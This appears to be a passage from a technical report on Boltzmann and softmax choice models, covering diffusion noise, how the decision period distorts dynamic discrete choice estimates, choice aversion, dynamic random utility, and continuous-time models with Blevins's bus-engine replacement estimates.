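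The diffusion also introduces an assumption about effort. Steering away from it at velocity u adds u²/(2σ²) per second to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the Boltzmann model turns into a penalty of u²/(2βσ²) per second. Effort is therefore penalized less in directions where the system is noisier. If a person's hand is twice as noisy sideways as forwards, a sideways correction incurs a quarter of the penalty of a forward one at the same velocity. That might be true of some machines, but it need not be true of people.

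A flat measure over waypoints can also produce a diffusion. If the cost of a trajectory includes an effort term of ½cu² per second, where u is velocity, the Boltzmann weight for a step of length h is Gaussian with variance h/(βc). This is Brownian motion with σ² = 1/(βc), so β controls both the noise and how strongly the person responds to the position cost. A smooth demonstration has much less jitter than Brownian motion, so fitting the model to it raises β, which reduces the noise. Path-integral methods fix σ separately, so β describes only the response to the position cost.

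Smooth movement is also a problem for them if the analyst estimates σ from the recordings. In Brownian motion, the squared steps over one second add up to about σ². A hand moving steadily at 0.5 metres per second covers 0.5h metres in each step of h seconds, so its squared steps over one second add up to 0.25h. The estimate of σ is then 0.16 with steps of 0.1 seconds and 0.05 with steps of 0.01 seconds. In the lane example, an estimate that shrinks this way would make β fall in proportion to h. Finer recordings would therefore make the driver look less rational, which is the opposite of the arm example, where more waypoints made the user look more rational. Adding the noise to acceleration instead of position gives smooth paths, but the same problem returns if the recorded accelerations are smooth too, so the analyst has to check whether they look like a diffusion.

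Nor can a diffusion with a fixed noise level describe someone who steadies their hand. Halving the standard deviation of every step adds

ln 2 + ⅛ − ½ ≈ 0.32

to the Kullback–Leibler divergence per step. This amount doesn't shrink with h, so the penalty is 3.2/β per second with ten steps a second and 32/β with a hundred. In the continuous limit it is infinite, and no finite reward could make the modelled person hold still more carefully.

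## Repeated economic decisions and the length of a period

In economists' dynamic discrete choice models, a person or firm repeatedly picks one of a few actions, taking the future into account. An action such as opening a shop costs the same however often the firm considers it, whereas a hundredth of a second of steering hardly changes where a car ends up. The models need a period between decisions, but often nothing in the firm's situation determines its length. Blevins (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games*, notes that researchers usually set it equal to the interval between observations. The same firm then decides once a year in annual data and twelve times a year in monthly data.

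### What a fresh draw is worth

In each period the firm draws a random utility for every action from a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/β. It sees the draws and takes the action with the highest total of immediate payoff, draw and discounted future value. The firm doesn't know its later draws, but it knows it will see them before choosing. The analyst never sees the draws, so to the analyst the choices follow a softmax. Before the draws, a menu is worth its log-sum value, plus a constant if the draws don't average zero. A choice among N equally good actions is therefore worth (ln N)/β more than one such action alone.

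With two actions and β = 1, that is 0.69 per decision. Before discounting, this adds up to 0.69 a year for a firm that decides annually and 8.3 for one that decides monthly. If a payoff next year counts for 0.95 times as much as one now, the choice is worth 13.9 over an unlimited future with annual decisions and 162.5 with monthly ones. The worked examples in this section do not come from a source unless one is named.

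This is the entropy bonus that softmax choice adds at every step. Making the bonus proportional to the length of the step worked for steering, but it fails for a decision such as opening a shop. It multiplies β by 12 when the period shrinks from a year to a month, which works if the difference in value between two actions also shrinks to a twelfth. The cost of opening a shop doesn't shrink. If opening is 2 units worse than waiting, the odds against it are e², or about 7 to 1, at β = 1, and e²⁴ to 1 at β = 12, so the firm would practically never open.

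### What the period does to an entry cost

Suppose a chain has a 10 per cent chance each year of opening a café in a given town, and never closes it once it opens. An analyst knows the café's profits, in units where β = 1, and wants to infer the cost of entry.

While the chain is outside the market, it can wait or enter. Let V be the value of being outside, G the value of an open café minus the entry cost, γ the discount factor per period and p the probability of entering in a period. Waiting has probability 1 − p = exp(γV − V), so

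V = −ln(1 − p)/(1 − γ) and G = γV + ln(p/(1 − p)).

An annual probability of 10 per cent corresponds to a monthly probability of 0.87 per cent. The last column of the table is for a café that, once open, also chooses between two equally good suppliers in every period.

| Decisions | Value of being outside | Entry cost minus value of café | Extra value of café from supplier choice |
|---|---|---|---|
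| Annual | 2.11 | 0.20 | 13.9 |
| Monthly | 2.06 | 2.68 | 162.5 |

Without the supplier choice, the monthly analyst infers an entry cost 2.49 units higher, close to ln 12. With twelve draws a year, the chain has about twelve times as many chances to get a draw that makes opening worthwhile, so only a higher cost can explain why it opens so rarely. The value of being outside hardly changes, because the chain nearly always waits.

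The supplier choice has a much larger effect. It makes an open café 149 units more valuable in the monthly model, but the chain is no more likely to open one, so the inferred entry cost must rise by another 149 units. An analyst who also estimates the café's running costs might instead infer higher running costs and a smaller rise in the entry cost.

### Liking and disliking larger menus

*Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) introduced the parameter κ behind the outgoing-link penalty in route choice. With β = 1, the model subtracts κ ln N from the log-sum value of a future menu of N actions. At κ = 0 this is the usual dynamic logit. At κ = 1 adding a second, equally good action leaves the menu's value unchanged, and above 1 it lowers the value. κ does not affect choices from a given menu, so an analyst can infer it only from choices that change which options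 are available later.

In one of their examples, a reader either subscribes to a magazine or decides about each issue separately. Leaving prices aside, a reader who would skip a share π of the issues is more likely to subscribe than not if κ exceeds −ln(1 − π)/ln 2. For someone who would skip one issue in five, the threshold is 0.32. At κ = 0, the value of deciding separately exceeds that of subscribing by −ln 0.8, or 0.22, per issue. If the example were extended from two issues to a year, ignoring discounting, this reader's odds against subscribing would be about 15 to 1 for a monthly magazine and 110,000 to 1 for a weekly one, assuming the reader likes each issue equally in both cases.

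Setting κ = 1 removes the effect of the period only when all the options are equally good. Each decision is then worth (1 − κ) ln N, which is zero at κ = 1 whether decisions are annual or monthly. The café chain's options are far from equal. Each period outside the market, the right to enter is worth −ln(1 − p) − κ ln 2. At κ = 1 this is −0.59 a year with annual decisions and −8.2 a year with monthly ones, so the chain would be better off without the choice. The right to enter is worth zero at κ = 0.15 in the annual model and at κ = 0.013 in the monthly one. A κ estimated with one period therefore can't be used unchanged in a model with another.

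The parameter κ also affects when people want to decide. Fudenberg and Strzalecki consider someone who will receive an outcome at a fixed date and can choose it either early or at the last moment. At κ = 0, an impatient person prefers to choose early because the draw brings a positive expected payoff at the moment of choice. At κ ≥ 1, choosing is a burden, so impatience favours delay, except that the person is indifferent when κ = 1 and the outcomes are equally good. Between 0 and 1, a higher κ always shifts preferences towards later decisions.

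The main theorem lists nine axioms. If the set of outcomes is rich enough, choices satisfy all nine exactly when they follow this model. The most informative axiom applies to two future menus, A and B, of the same size. If a person offered every item in both menus next period would choose from A more often than from B, that person must be more likely to pick A than B now. Extending this rule to menus of different sizes gives κ = 0, and comparing the average probability per item instead gives κ = 1. Under another axiom, duplicating every item in both menus leaves the odds between them unchanged.

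The theorem thus restates a dispute about formulas as one about observable choices, which uniquely determine κ and the discount factor. But it treats the periods as given, and none of its axioms relates a person's annual choices to their monthly ones. Fudenberg and Strzalecki knew of no evidence on how many people prefer larger or smaller menus, or earlier or later decisions.

One interpretation of κ = 1 is that attention is costly and choosing uniformly at random costs nothing. *Rational Inattention Dynamics* (Steiner, Stewart and Matějka, 2016) derives a similar rule from the cost of information, but that rule favours the chooser's optimal default rather than uniform choice. The default serves as a reference measure. The model fits choice data as well as dynamic logit, but predicts different behaviour when circumstances change.

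### Shocks to actions and Bayesian rationality

Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, object that dynamic logit gives every action its own random draw, including actions that only change which options will be available later. But a rational person who expects to learn more about their own tastes should value a future menu only for what they expect to get from it. Such a person would never be better off giving up an option, or worse off waiting for information if the delay itself has no downside.

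They prove that models with independent draws for every action violate both principles. Given a choice between a menu with one item and a menu with that item plus another, the modelled person sometimes picks the smaller menu. With Gumbel draws, two equally good items and a discount factor of 0.95, this happens 34 per cent of the time. If the extra item is better on average than the original, making the draws more variable makes the person more likely to pick the smaller menu, even though more variable tastes make flexibility more valuable.

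Suppose a student has two offers from PhD programmes and can decide before or after the visit days, with no penalty for waiting. A Bayesian student would wait, but the modelled student decides early more than half the time, because deciding early brings the draws forward. The majority can be tiny (50.8 per cent if the programmes are equally good and the discount factor is 0.95), so the result counts more against the model's interpretation than against its fit. Raising κ doesn't solve the problem, because any value that makes the student usually wait also makes people usually pick smaller menus, as Frick and colleagues point out.

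The extra draws can also distort estimates. Suppose someone can consume a now, or wait a period and then choose between a and b, which are equally good on average. Tastes for each act of consumption are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the true discount factor is 0.7. The better of two such draws averages 0.56, so waiting is worth 0.39, and the person consumes now 35 per cent of the time. An analyst who gives waiting a draw of its own makes the comparison √2 times as noisy. The value of waiting must then be √2 times as large to reproduce the 35 per cent, which raises the estimated discount factor to 0.99. Frick and colleagues prove more generally that, for symmetric, single-peaked draws, the estimate is too high when most people wait and too low when most don't.

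They recommend attaching the draws to consumption where possible, as Ariel Pakes did in a 1986 study of patent renewals, but this makes some choices certain. In an example from Fudenberg and Strzalecki, someone choosing on the day picks x over y 51 per cent of the time. If this person must commit one period ahead and will learn nothing in between, a model with draws only for consumption predicts x every time, which seems no more believable than the student's haste. Statistical estimation also fails if people do something the model gives zero probability. Frick and colleagues suggest mixing both kinds of draw and estimating the weight from data.

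Draws for consumption don't determine the length of the period either. If tastes change completely every month, a monthly model still has twelve draws a year. But the modeller can let tastes persist for a time measured in years, so that a shorter period adds decisions without adding the same amount of new randomness.

### Letting decisions arrive at a rate

In 2016, Arcidiacono, Bayer, Blevins and Ellickson introduced a continuous-time model without a fixed period. Opportunities to decide arrive at random, at an average rate of η per unit of time. (This rate is written λ in the papers, but λ is the temperature in this report.) Between decisions, the firm earns a steady flow of profit. When an opportunity arrives, the firm draws a random utility for each action and chooses as before.

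Blevins uses the example of a manager who decides when to replace bus engines. Let V(k) be the value of a bus in mileage bin k, u(k) its running payoff, g the rate at which it moves up a bin, K the cost of a new engine and d the discount rate. Rearranging the paper's equation gives

dV(k) = u(k) + g[V(k + 1) − V(k)] + η ln(1 + exp(V(1) − K − V(k))).

The last term is the log-sum value minus V(k), multiplied by the arrival rate. Two equally good actions that don't change the state are therefore worth η ln 2 per unit of time. Each decision can still move the bus from bin k to bin 1, so the softmax doesn't approach random choice as it did when the time step shrank.

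The model's implications don't depend on how often someone collects data. Its solution is a matrix M of rates at which the bus moves between states, and the entries of exp(ΔM) are the probabilities of those moves over an interval Δ. Monthly and annual observations use the same M with a different Δ, and the product of twelve monthly transition matrices is exactly the annual one. In the usual discrete-time model, by contrast, twelve monthly softmax choices generally don't combine into an annual softmax with the same costs. The continuous-time model also allows a firm to enter and leave within a year.

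In *Nested Pseudo Likelihood Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, Blevins and Kim (2023) simulated five competing firms in continuous time. They report that fitting a discrete-time model to such data can severely bias estimates of the entry cost and the effect of competition.

Random timing alone doesn't remove the dependence on how often decisions are made, though. Blevins and Kim show that if all firms move at the same random moments, and nothing else changes in between, the model is a discrete-time one with a different discount factor. The average wait between moves, 1/η, replaces the period. With the café's discounting, the supplier choice is worth 13.5 at one decision a year and 162 at twelve, almost the same as before. The advantage of random timing is that η describes the firm, so it doesn't change when the analyst switches from annual to monthly records.

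### Learning the rate from bus engines

The analyst sees when the manager replaces an engine, but not when the manager considers replacing it and does nothing. The observed replacement rate in bin k is η × p(k), where η is the rate at which the manager makes decisions and p(k) is the probability of replacing at each one. A low replacement rate can mean that the manager rarely makes a decision, or makes them often and nearly always keeps the engine.

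If p(k) is small, these explanations are almost impossible to tell apart. The replacement rate is then about η exp(V(1) − K − V(k)), and the last term of the value equation is approximately the same. Multiplying η by 12 and adding ln 12 to K leaves both unchanged, as with the café's entry cost. The data can separate η from K only if replacement becomes likely at some mileage, because the replacement rate then levels off towards η.

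Blevins therefore has to assume that the replacement cost is the same at every mileage, that the arrival rate is constant (or takes one value for low mileage and another for high), and that the draws follow the Gumbel distribution, which determines the shape of the replacement-rate curve. Monthly snapshots add another difficulty because several matrices M can produce the same monthly probabilities. But in a single event, a bus either moves up one mileage bin or gets a new engine, so with 90 bins only 178 of the 8,010 conceivable moves between states are possible. This restriction rules out most of the matrices.

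The records are the ones John Rust used in 1987, covering 162 buses and 15,406 bus-months. Earlier work with the continuous-time model had treated the arrival rate as known, so Blevins compares a rate fixed at one decision a month with an estimated rate.

| | Rate fixed at 1 a month | Rate estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per month | 1 | 0.032 |
| Mileage cost | 0.533 | 1.257 |
| Replacement cost | 8.081 | 8.072 |

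The estimated rate is one decision every 31 months. The data clearly reject monthly decisions, but separate rates for low and high mileage don't significantly improve the fit. The estimated mileage cost is more than twice what it is when the rate is fixed at one decision per month, while the replacement cost hardly changes. Blevins explains that a manager who decided every month and cared this much about mileage would replace engines more often than the records show, so fixing the rate at one per month lowers the estimated mileage cost.

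It is hard to believe that a bus company thinks about each engine only once in two and a half years. The estimate does imply that even the most worn engine has only about a 3 per cent chance of replacement in any month, so the replacement rate in the records presumably levels off at high mileage. Rare decisions would cause this, but so would differences between buses that the model leaves out, since the engines that reach high mileage may be the ones in good condition. (The discount rate of 0.05 is also fixed in advance. With months as the unit of time, that is very steep for a company, and it affects the estimated costs too.)

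Simulations support the method when its assumptions hold. With 3,200 simulated buses and a true mileage cost of 2, the average estimate was 1.995 from complete records, 2.014 from monthly snapshots and 2.009 from snapshots every eight months. With 200 buses, the averages were between 2.05 and 2.09, and the spread of the estimates was about a fifth wider with eight-monthly snapshots than with complete records. In a separate simulation of two competing firms, the average estimated entry cost was close to the true value, but the spread of the estimates was about six times as large with snapshots as with a record of every event.

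In larger problems analysts often have to assume a value for the rate, because estimating it means solving the whole model again for every trial value of the parameters. The faster two-step methods for games with many firms take the rate as known, and Blevins leaves their extension to an unknown rate for future research.

A wrong assumption about the decision rate can greatly distort a forecast even if it barely affects the fit. Suppose a subsidy made new engines free, so that K = 0. A new engine is at least as good as the old one, so the manager would choose replacement in at least half of all decisions. With the rate fixed at 1 per month, each bus would get a new engine every one to two months on average. With the estimated rate, it would get one every 31 to 62 months.
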